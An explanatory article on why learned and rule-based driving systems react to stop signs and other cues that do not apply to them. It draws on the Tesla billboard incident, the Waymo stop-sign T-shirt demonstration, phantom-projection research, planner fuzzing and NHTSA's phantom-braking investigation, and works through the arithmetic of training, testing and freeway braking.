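# Context-Blind Driving: Why Learned Driving Systems React to Stop Signs and Other Cues That Do Not Apply

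## How a car learns to drive, and what context means

Context-blind driving is a failure in which an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a car, reacts to an object such as a stop sign without regard to its context. An object's context is the set of facts that determine whether it matters: which road the sign faces, which lane the car is in, and whether the sign is real or only a picture. In the opposite failure, the car drives on past a real hazard because the hazard has an unfamiliar form. Systems that learn to drive from examples are prone to both failures because a recording shows that a driver stopped but not why.

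### From sensors to steering

A driving system must continually turn sensor readings into movement. Robotaxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carry three main kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar uses laser light to measure distance and capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras capture the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

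Engineers can divide the rest of the work among separate parts. A perception system turns the raw readings into objects with positions, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) described an early Waymo research system of this type, with a trained network as the planner. Its perception system drew the scene from above as a set of simple images, with other road users as boxes and lanes shaded according to the state of the traffic lights. Stop signs came from a map the developers had prepared. From these images the network predicted ten future positions of the car, a fifth of a second apart, which the controller converted into steering and braking.

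An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes a research model that takes in camera video and a text route and outputs the points the car should pass through. In the purest version of this design, engineers have no intermediate list of objects to inspect when the car behaves oddly. A system with separate parts has a different weakness, because its planner can use only what the perception system passes on. If perception reports "stop sign, 40 metres ahead" but omits that the sign is lying on the back of a truck, the planner cannot recover that fact.

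### Learning from recorded drivers

Both designs can use imitation learning, in which developers record an expert driver, cut the recordings into short examples, and train a network to produce what the expert did next. Bansal and colleagues used about 26 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving.

That was not enough for good driving. In simulation, the researchers placed their purely imitative model off-centre in its lane ahead of a curve, and it failed to recover in any of 20 trials. Expert drivers seldom wander out of their lane, so the recordings contained little about how to get back. When the model drives, small errors carry the car into positions that the recordings barely cover, where its output gets worse and the errors build up. The researchers then added examples in which they had artificially pushed the car off its path. Models trained on those examples recovered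 in about half of the trials, and two versions that also put less weight on pure imitation recovered in all of them.

The drifting car is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. A change of road type is a simpler example. Bansal and colleagues removed all highway driving from their data because the model's input reached only 64 metres ahead, which a car at 65 miles per hour covers in 2.2 seconds. A model trained this way would have to extrapolate from city streets to drive on a highway.

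### What a stop sign requires

A driver who notices a stop sign has to know whether it is real, active, and applies to the road the driver is on. People judge this so quickly that they rarely notice doing it, but traffic law explicitly defines much of what they are judging.

In Texas, Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.304* defines an official traffic-control device as one that a public body or officer with jurisdiction has put up to regulate, warn or guide traffic. A stop sign pictured in an advertisement does not meet that definition, however accurate the picture is.

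Even a genuine sign does not always apply. An older version of the national sign manual, reproduced by the City of Lawrence, Kansas (2006), allows portable and part-time stop signs only in emergencies and temporary traffic-control zones. Drivers must obey such a sign while it stands at the roadside, but not after a road crew has loaded it onto a truck. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Compliance With Traffic-Control Device*, drivers need not obey a sign when a police officer, traffic officer or escort flagger directs them otherwise, and the sign cannot be enforced if it is out of position or illegible.

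Drivers also have to judge whether a sign applies to them. The Texas Legislature requires drivers to obey an "applicable" device. A stop sign at the mouth of a side road is real and active, and drivers on the main road can often see it, but it applies only to traffic coming out of the side road. The manual text from Lawrence lists a street that enters a through highway among the places where a stop sign may belong, so drivers on the through highway can expect to pass stop signs that don't apply to them. A sign's position helps show which traffic it applies to, because the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the current national manual, requires authorities to install regulatory signs at or near the place where the regulation applies.

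An applicable sign is a real, active sign that governs the lane or road the car is using. Drivers judge whether a stop sign applies from its post, its angle, the layout of the junction and any officer directing traffic there, because the red octagon alone is not enough to tell.

### A rule that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training clips that show a stop sign. In 9,990 of them, the right action is to stop. In the other ten, the sign is on a truck, in an advert or on a side road, and the right action is to drive on. A network could learn either the rule "stop whenever a sign is visible" or the correct rule, "stop when the sign applies".

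Let *p* be the share of clips in which the visible sign calls for a stop. The crude rule is right in that share of clips and the correct rule is right in all of them, so their scores differ by 1 − *p*. In the training clips, the difference is 0.001. On a freeway, where the only visible stop signs are on cargo, adverts or side roads, *p* is zero and the difference is 1.

| Clips showing a stop sign | "Stop whenever a sign is visible" | "Stop when the sign applies" |
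|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training clips | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same clips, if the recorded drivers rolled through 50 of the required stops | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Freeway clips with no applicable sign | 0% | 100% |

The middle row accounts for mistakes by the human drivers the system learns from. Fifty rolling stops, a modest number in 10,000 clips, would add to each rule's error five times the difference between the two rules' errors.

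Training usually uses a graded penalty instead of a count of right answers, but this changes little. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. A network that gives "stop" and "go" equal probability has a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.693, per clip. If it learns only to detect stop signs, its best policy is to give "stop" a probability of 0.999 in every clip, which reduces the average penalty to about 0.008. A perfect network would have a penalty of zero. Detecting the sign therefore achieves about 99% of the possible reduction, and learning everything about context would add only the remaining 1%. In a training set of a million clips, most of them without any stop sign, the ten exceptions affect the average penalty even less.

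Testing on more clips from the same roads would do little to distinguish the two rules. A set of 1,000 new clips with stop signs would contain one exception on average. There is about a 37% chance that it would contain none, in which case the two rules would get identical scores.

Nor is it enough to check that the network responds to the sign. Bansal and colleagues ran their final model in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and it behaved correctly in all of them. That is good evidence that the model used the sign. But a model with the crude rule would pass the same test, because it too stops when the sign is there and drives on when it is gone. To separate the rules, a tester needs a paired control, here a scene with a visible stop sign that does not apply. (The crude rule would also have done less damage in their system, which took its stop signs from a map and so had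 no way to pick one up from an advert.)

The same researchers also found that a model can score better on recorded data and still drive worse. On 10,000 recorded test examples, their purely imitative model stayed closer to the expert's path than their final model did. But in simulation, where each action changed what came next, the final model drove far better.

A network will not necessarily learn the crude rule. It might learn the correct one, or memorise the ten exceptions without learning what they have in common. A dataset a thousand times larger, with the same proportions, would contain 10,000 exceptions, which may well be enough to learn from. But training penalises the crude rule only slightly more than the correct one, and the developer cannot tell from a 99.9% score which rule the network has learned. The crude rule is one form of what researchers call causal confusion, in which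 a model acts on something that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it.

On the freeway, a car following the crude rule would brake to a halt in fast traffic because of a sign on a passing truck. This is a hypothetical example to illustrate the mechanism. Reports of real cars that braked for a sign on a billboard or for similar objects need to be examined separately.

### Two opposite failures

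Stopping for a sign that does not apply is half of the problem. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) study scenes in which a familiar object means something different because it is outside its usual setting. They distinguish two ways a car can get such a scene wrong.

One failure is reacting to a cue that does not apply. For example, a digital billboard at night might show a life-size car with glowing brake lights. Brake lights on a real car ahead are a good reason to slow down, but a system that responds only to the pattern will also brake hard at speed for the billboard.

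In the other, the car misses a hazard in an unfamiliar form. A fire hose usually sits coiled on a fire engine, where passing drivers can ignore it. At a fire, the hose may lie across the lane, full of water, and the driver must stop before it and wait for someone to wave the car through. A system that classifies the hose as flat debris drives over it. Adejumo and colleagues based 42 of the 112 scenarios in their collection, including this one, on documented incidents. They extrapolated the other 70, including the one with the brake lights, from the same mechanisms.

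A simple remedy for one of these failures can worsen the other. If a developer made a car less ready to brake for odd objects, it would stop for fewer billboards but might drive over more fire hoses. Making the car more cautious would have the reverse effect. Better interpretation of the scene would help with both failures, and developers have several ways of trying to achieve it.

### How the systems of 2026 supply context

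Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design, which combines features of the separate-parts and end-to-end approaches. One component merges camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, in this case using Google's Gemini. It handles rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can still signal that the car should turn around or take another route. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

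These components train together, as in an end-to-end model, but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's 2026 account calls this layer "non-negotiable". The account also describes the company's detailed maps as a "prior", meaning advance knowledge that leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

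Each of these pieces could help with a misleading stop sign. A map can hold the permanent signs at a junction, but a temporary sign is almost by definition missing from it. The vision-language model may recognise an advert as an advert, but by Waymo's own description it is too slow for real-time control. A layer that enforces the law on stop signs first has to establish which signs apply, which is the original problem. Waymo also argues for letting data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. The 10,000 clips suggest that this can work only if the data contain enough scenes in which the same object calls for different actions. Waymo is making a case for its own product against camera-only and purely end-to-end rivals, and it gives no measurements of what each component contributes.

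Developers can also limit the conditions in which a system is designed to drive, known as its operational design domain. The standard vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system meant only for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with no construction under way. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the car must also detect when it is outside its domain, and then hand over to a human or reach a safe state by itself.

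A car's operating domain can also shrink. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that included entering a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued its service on surface streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Such a restriction keeps the car away from a class of unfamiliar scenes, but it does much less about misleading objects on permitted roads, such as an advert with a stop sign in it, which can hang over any street.

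The last resort is remote assistance, in which a distant human gives information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cites an unusual road closure as a case where a truck might need this help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. This works well when a car has stopped in front of something it cannot classify. It offers little protection against confident mistakes, because if the system classifies an advert as a stop sign and its estimates show no doubt, nothing triggers a request.

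## Cars that braked for signs and objects that did not apply to them

In April 2021, a Tesla stopped in the middle of a road for a stop sign pictured on a billboard, which reminded drivers to stop for school buses. The car's owner, Andy Weedman, was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. According to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*, the Model 3 had braked hard several times on that stretch of road, which had no stop sign, before Weedman noticed the billboard. He then filmed the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop there. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder Of Why* describes the pictured sign as being next to a police officer who, if real, would have been about 20 feet tall.

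The picture probably caused the stops, since the car braked repeatedly at the one place where the picture was visible. If the software relied on a digital map, a wrong entry in the map could also have made the car stop there every time. Covering the billboard and driving past again would have shown which explanation was right, but neither report describes anyone trying this.

Business Insider reports that Tesla released a feature called Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in early 2020, in beta, and that owners had to switch it on themselves. Soon after the release, another owner filmed a Tesla slowing for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road and then carrying on. This suggests that the cameras could mistake roadside advertising for a stop sign, which makes the map explanation less likely for the billboard too. Little is publicly known about the software, so it remains unclear whether Tesla's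 perception software failed to tell a picture from a sign or passed on a correct description that the planner did not use.

Tesla could presumably have trained its cars to ignore stop signs on billboards. Jalopnik pointed out that a real stop sign can look from the car like part of a billboard behind it, and a car trained this way might then drive through a junction without stopping. The same article suggested putting a machine-readable code on official signs so that cars could detect pictures and counterfeits. But a genuine sign lying on the back of a truck would still carry a valid code.

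### Traffic lights on a truck, a flag and the moon

In June 2021, a Tesla was following a truck that carried traffic lights as cargo. The car's screen, which shows objects the software detects, displayed one traffic light after another on the road ahead. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) notes that the detections were arguably correct, because there really were traffic lights in front of the car. The display did not indicate that they were cargo. Adejumo and colleagues study this kind of semantic anomaly.

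According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car does not seem to have braked for the traffic lights on the truck. The planner may have discarded lights that were nowhere near a junction, the lights may not have looked red, or the feature that responds to traffic lights may have been off. It is impossible to tell which from a video of the screen. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* called it lucky that the truck was not carrying stop signs, which might have halted the car on the highway. Stop signs are a harder case because they look the same on a truck as on a post, while a traffic light gives an instruction only when it is lit.

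*Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes an earlier video, from October 2020, in which a Model 3 faces two flags at a Coop service station. The car's screen showed the rounded red and orange letters as traffic lights, which flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the cloth. Schrader does not mention any braking. The software misidentified the letters, whereas in the truck case it identified the object correctly but missed its circumstances. Recognizing that the letters were on a flag would have helped to correct the mistake.

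Another Tesla's software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Futurism's *Lunar Traffic Law* reports that the car held a steady 64 mph on the highway as its screen repeatedly displayed the false light. A false object on the screen is therefore weak evidence of what a car will do. Among these incidents, a change of speed was reported only for the billboard and the Burger King sign, and only the billboard made a car stop.

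### A stop sign on a T-shirt

Waymo robotaxis stopped for Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, when he stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. Robotaxis have no driver to overrule such a mistake. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the demonstration under May 2024.

Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for Carr himself. According to Carscoops, he came out from behind parked cars in the first video, and a careful driver might stop for anyone who did that. Carr then repeated the test from the footpath, and CarExpert reports that the cars stopped in three of four further attempts.

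Those attempts weaken the objection but do not rule it out. Their significance depends on how often a Waymo car would stop for the same man in a plain shirt. If it would stop half the time, three or more stops in four attempts would happen by chance about 31% of the time. If it would stop one time in ten, that figure falls to about 0.4%. Carr could have tested this by standing in the same place in a plain shirt. CarExpert reports something close to such a control, saying that the cars drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt would be informative, but walking away is a weaker test because it removes the pedestrian as well as the shirt.

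Even if the shirt was the cause, the cars' response was partly reasonable. Crossing guards and road workers also stand at the roadside with a stop sign at about chest height, and a car must obey them. A system that ignored every sign held or worn by a person would be dangerous near a school. A human driver can tell that Carr is not a crossing guard because there is no handle, uniform, crossing or children. CarExpert's report includes no explanation from Waymo, so it is unclear whether the software detected a sign, a person about to step out, or both.

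### Signs that appeared for a fraction of a second

None of these people controlled everything the car could see. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Phantom of the ADAS* by choosing when a false object appeared. They tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver but does not drive the car. They call their false objects phantoms, images without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as real.

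In one experiment on a closed road, the researchers projected a human figure onto the road surface, and the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph. In another, they played an ordinary video advert on a screen in front of the car, with a stop sign inserted for half a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the road. The Mobileye device issued false alerts for projected signs and for signs hidden in adverts.

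These results strengthen the case that a picture alone stopped Weedman's car, since the screen was temporary and not on any map. A press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* gives 0.42 seconds as the duration that reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye, but Nassi and colleagues give 0.125 seconds for the Tesla on their project page. At either duration, a human driver could easily miss the image and have no idea why the car had braked.

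The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected a solid object where the figure was projected. Nassi and colleagues suspect, from the car's behaviour, that Tesla had adopted a "better safe than sorry" policy of reacting to anything the camera detects, even if no other sensor confirms it. They attribute the weakness to the detector's training. A phantom has the outline and colours of a real object, and the training pictures included no phantoms labelled as fakes.

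### Checking a sign's surroundings

The researchers' proposed remedy, GhostBusters, is a second check on each sign that the detector finds. It cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the camera image and passes them to four small neural networks:

- The context network looks at the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
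- The light network looks for unusual brightness.
- The depth network uses the way the image shifts as the car moves to estimate whether the scene is flat.

A fifth network uses their outputs to classify the object as real or fake. The context network's training is the part most relevant to misleading signs. The researchers collected road images, blanked out the centre of each, and trained the network to tell which ones had contained a sign. To do this, it has to learn where signs usually stand.

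Without rejecting any real signs, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms in recorded test images, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained for the same task. Seven existing sign detectors let through between 81% and 99.7% of phantoms on their own, but only about 0.01% after the researchers added GhostBusters. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

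The finding that no real signs were rejected needs some care, because a car that wrongly rejects a stop sign could drive through a junction. The test set had 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had shown real signs, a run with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700, and a large fleet passes 1,700 signs very quickly.

It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the researchers recorded their real signs at night on city streets and their phantoms on nine surfaces. A printed billboard in daylight does not glow like a projection, so the light network would probably contribute less. A genuine stop sign on a truck has the right surface and brightness, so its position is the main clue. A stop sign on a side road should pass all four checks, since it is real and correctly placed. GhostBusters tests whether a sign is authentic and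 plausibly placed, but not whether it applies to the car's own lane. Some later monitors use language models for that wider judgement.

### What later tests on commercial cars found

Later tests on commercial cars only partly support the earlier findings. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from major brands, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They studied the opposite error, in which someone alters a real sign so that the car fails to recognise it. Academic researchers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when such alterations were used on recognition models they had not been designed for.

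Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of car, sign type and alteration, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model. A weakness can therefore appear in every test of one product and be absent from another, so the results of the phantom experiments, which covered one Tesla model and one Mobileye device, may not hold for other products.

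Another of their findings makes false signs more worrying. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when the car had passed the sign's position. (Only two of the models recognised stop signs at all, and one of those two kept them in memory.)

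This kind of memory helps a car when a truck briefly blocks its view of a real sign. It also makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a trick has an independent 50% chance of working each time. To hide a real sign, the trick must work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To plant a false sign in memory, it needs to work only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

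Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate for hidden signs does not imply that cars have become equally resistant to false ones. They also drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and recorded what the dashboard displayed, so their results do not show whether any of the cars would have braked.

### Planners that stopped for boxes and bicycles

A car can also stop needlessly when its perception is perfect. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for this failure in the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They gave the planners the exact position, size and type of every object, so misperception could not be the cause.

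The researchers first described scenes in which the right action was to keep going. For example, if all the stationary objects are outside the lane, the car should continue along it. They then used a program, PlanFuzz, to move objects within those limits until a planner stopped anyway. Each scene found this way works as a paired control.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could make it give up a necessary lane change, and one could trigger an emergency stop. In the simplest case, Apollo kept a margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object, even if the object was outside the lane. Objects just outside both edges of a 2.7-metre city lane would therefore leave 1.9 metres of usable width. Apollo's default car was 2.11 metres wide including its mirrors, so the planner classified an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin was three times as large.

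Apollo's planner had another flaw at junctions where every approach has a stop sign and vehicles leave in order of arrival. It kept a list of the vehicles and bicycles that had arrived before the car and waited for each to leave. The list included bicycles up to five metres from a lane, so in simulation the car waited indefinitely at an otherwise empty junction for a bicycle parked on the roadside.

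The researchers also tested one of the flaws on data from a real car. They marked out a lane in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a bin outside it, and drove a sensor-equipped car along the lane by hand. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it produced a stop decision for every frame.

Both planners used rules that engineers had written, not behaviour learned from examples. The researchers attributed eight of the nine flaws to excessive caution and one to a likely programming error. Hand-written rules can therefore produce this kind of context-blindness too. A fixed margin stays the same wherever an object is and however fast the car is going, much as a crude learned rule applies whichever road a sign faces.

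A smaller margin might fix this, but it could also bring the car too close to objects that do matter. Wan and colleagues suggest varying the margin with speed, since a slow car needs less room, but they leave the design of such a rule to future work.

The researchers did not test any commercial robotaxis, but they cite a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. They suspected the planner because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, although Waymo had not published a cause. The car twice called for remote assistance, which they said made matters worse.

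Qi Alfred Chen, a member of the team, told the university's Brian Bell that a box, bicycle or cone might be enough to cause a dangerous stop in a street or on a freeway off-ramp. The planners stop because their designers treated stopping as the cautious choice, which it often isn't at freeway speed.

### Unexplained braking at highway speed

Drivers have reported needless braking on highways far more often than stops for billboards, but their reports seldom identify a cause. On February 16, 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints over nine months and estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars. Owners said the cars braked suddenly while adaptive cruise control and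 related features were in use, often several times in one trip. Many called this "phantom braking". The term does not imply a projected image like those Nassi and colleagues used.

By May 4, the agency had 758 reports, according to the letter in which NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for data. The count had more than doubled in 11 weeks, but this does not mean that the cars had become twice as likely to brake. The agency's closing report, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), notes that complaints rose around public events, including the opening of the investigation, a recall and media coverage. (It also puts the number of complaints at the opening at 314 instead of 354, without explaining the difference.)

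The agency ultimately received 1,182 complaints from a population of 695,000 cars. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to 25,900. The agency found no collisions, injuries or deaths. In a typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and drivers usually ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator.

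Many of the incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road, which suggests that the software may have classified some shadows as obstacles. Another possible cause is Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data partly matched the timing of that change.

Some Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023) also associated harsh braking with the switch from radar to cameras. One said the car slowed from 80 mph to about 40 mph almost instantly on an interstate in perfect weather, and the car behind nearly hit it. That driver stopped using the system for about a month.

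Removing radar plausibly contributed, since radar can provide independent evidence that the road ahead is clear. But the Model X that braked for a projected figure had radar, so the sensor is not enough to prevent false braking if the software lets the camera overrule it. The complaints also do not show how many of these events resembled the billboard case, because a driver who sees only an empty road cannot report which shadow, sign or distant object the car was reacting to.

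Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022, partly to reduce unexpected braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but fading publicity could also have reduced reporting, and the published counts cannot separate the two effects.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. It cited a low demonstrated hazard and said that the gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. The agency also said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

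### Why a stop is not a safe default on a freeway

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) initially modeled false braking as having no effect on safety, and presumably as just an annoyance to the driver. The paper also warned that needless braking could hurt the people in the car or cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), with hard braking at 7 m/s², that distance is about 60 metres.

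Suppose a second car is following one second behind at the same speed, which leaves a gap of 29 metres. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 43.5 metres before it starts braking and needs another 60 metres to stop, for a total of 103.5 metres. That is 14.5 metres more than the 89 metres available, which is the 29-metre gap plus the 60 metres the first car travels while stopping. The second car hits the first about 3.5 seconds after the first car starts braking, at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (23 mph).

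Both cars brake equally hard, so their braking distances cancel out. If the second car repeats the first car's braking pattern 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by the speed the first car loses multiplied by that delay. The same rule applies to the partial slowdowns in the Tesla complaints.

| Speed lost by the car in front, starting from 65 mph | Gap lost | Gap left from 29 metres |
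|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 22.3 m |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m | 15.6 m |
| 40 mph | 26.8 m | 2.2 m |
| 65 mph (full stop) | 43.5 m | None: collision |

The first two rows cover the range of the typical complaint, and they help explain how so many reports could include no collisions. The interstate driver's account also fits the figures. At 80 mph, a one-second gap is about 36 metres. A loss of 40 mph would take up 27 metres of that, leaving the following car about two car lengths behind. A driver who was following more closely or reacted more slowly would have hit the Tesla.

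The following driver could avoid the full-stop collision by braking harder than the car in front, at about 9.2 m/s², which is close to the limit for good tyres on a dry road. A longer gap would also work. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap in seconds must be at least as long as the reaction time. Formal safe-distance rules use similar calculations to set the minimum following distance, but the car in front cannot control the gap behind it.

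The car does control how hard it brakes. If it slowed at 2 m/s² instead of 7, the second driver could stop in time by braking gently, at about 2.2 m/s². A system that is uncertain about a distant object can therefore slow gradually while it gathers more evidence. The object must be far enough away, because stopping at 2 m/s² takes 210 metres. If the car slows to a complete stop, it is also left stationary in a live lane, and each driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 104 metres to react and stop.

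A planner therefore has to weigh the risk of stopping unnecessarily against the risk of hitting something real. The regulator found a low hazard in the Tesla complaints, but that finding does not necessarily apply to robotaxis. In most of those incidents, a human driver could see that the road was clear and pressed the accelerator. Without a driver, the same false detection could bring the car to a complete stop.

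## Teaching a model to stop only for the signs that apply to it

A driving system that can detect stop signs still needs a way to tell which of them apply to it. Engineers can write a test by hand, such as one that compares each sign with a map, or train a model on scenes in which the same sign requires different actions. Either approach has to handle many cases besides a red octagon on a post.

### Stop signs that don't always mean stop

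In June 2020, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, described this variety in a talk at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells image-recognition tools, summarized his examples. Some of Tesla's images showed signs that were partly hidden or not on a post. Some signs came with exceptions, so not every driver had to stop. Others applied only some of the time, such as signs on school buses, on swinging gates or held by road workers.

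A viewer's notes on the talk, *Workshop on Scalability in Autonomous Driving* (2020), describe a harder case, in which a stop sign stood straight ahead of the car but applied only to a lane turning left. Drivers following the main road as it curved right did not have to stop. Whether such a sign applies depends on where each lane goes.

More pictures of stop signs should help with detection problems such as hidden signs and odd mountings. For signs with exceptions or signs on swinging gates, labellers must also record whether the sign applied to the car at that moment. Karpathy said that Tesla's labelling instructions changed all the time. Because customers were already using the product, he added, "You cannot do just 95 percent [of cases] and call it a day." Roboflow reported that Tesla's cars sent back millions of images a day, which gave the company an unusually good chance of finding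 rare signs.

Even so, Weedman's Tesla stopped for the billboard about ten months after the talk. Either Tesla had not yet collected enough examples of that kind, or the examples it had did not teach the model the difference.

### Comparing a sign with a map

According to the viewer's notes, Karpathy also contrasted Tesla's approach with that of competitors who first build detailed lidar maps of roads and lanes. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, patented a way to use such maps to interpret stop signs (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2016, *Stop sign detection and response*). Abhijit Ogale, one of the inventors, later co-wrote the ChauffeurNet paper.

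In the patented method, the car's computer identifies an object as a stop sign, works out its coordinates, and checks whether the map shows a stop sign at the same place. If it does, the computer checks that the detected sign has the size and angle expected from the car's position. If these match, the computer treats the sign as permanent and uses the map to decide whether it applies and how to respond. In one example, a car approaching a junction detects two stop signs that are both on the map, and the computer determines from their positions and angles that only one applies to the car.

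The map can also make the car respond to a sign that its sensors have not detected, such as one covered by leaves. But the car would presumably keep stopping after a road authority removed the sign, until someone updated the map.

If the sign is not on the map, the computer considers the sign's height, size and distance from the lane, whether it is upright, and whether it is near a person, a school bus or traffic cones. An upside-down sign, for example, is probably one that a worker is carrying rather than holding up. A small sign held high in the car's lane, next to a person, probably belongs to a crossing guard or a construction worker. A larger and higher sign within a few metres of the lane is probably a permanent sign missing from the map.

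The type of sign also determines how long the car waits. At a junction, ordinary traffic law applies. At a sign fixed beside a crosswalk, the car may have to wait until there are no pedestrians nearby. At a movable sign in its lane, the car waits until someone takes the sign out of the lane.

These rules would help with some of the incidents described earlier, but not reliably. The stop sign on Weedman's billboard would have had no counterpart on the map, but the example in the patent sets only minimum values for height and size, so a large picture close enough to the road could still pass as a permanent sign. The sign on Jason Carr's T-shirt was small and next to a person, though Carr stood at the roadside, not in the lane. A stop sign on the back of a truck is movable and in the car's lane, so the last rule would have the car wait for it to leave unless an earlier step had ruled it out.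 Silver and colleagues say the computer may use any number of these clues, and much depends on how an engineer weighs them. Their patent describes what Google had proposed by 2015 and does not show what Waymo cars run today.

### Filtering signs by position and direction

A more recent system gives every sign a separate label for relevance. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the chipmaker Qualcomm developed with recordings from more than 60 countries. The software uses a lane map to check whether a sign is in or near the area where the car can drive. It labels signs viewed from behind as irrelevant, and signs more than 100 metres away as irrelevant for the moment. Finally, a classifier determines whether the sign's content, such as a speed limit for one particular lane, applies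 to the car's path.

Lidar helps identify the back of a sign. The front has a reflective coating that returns a strong laser signal, and the back usually does not. Adding lidar data raised the share of correct "back of sign" labels from 81% to 83%.

The researchers chose the 100-metre limit with highway speed-limit changes in mind. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), it gives the car 3.3 seconds of warning. To stop within that distance, the car would have to brake immediately at 4.5 m/s², more than twice the gentle rate discussed earlier. The 100-metre limit therefore suits speed-limit changes better than unexpected stops.

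The published tests of relevance cover only the position check. In the simpler version, a sign counted as relevant if it stood within 5 metres of the nearest lane. This rule found 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs it marked as relevant were correct. The researchers then also required the sign to lie inside an area drawn around the lanes. The 54% figure rose to 64% without any more relevant signs being missed, and overall accuracy rose from 71% to 76%.

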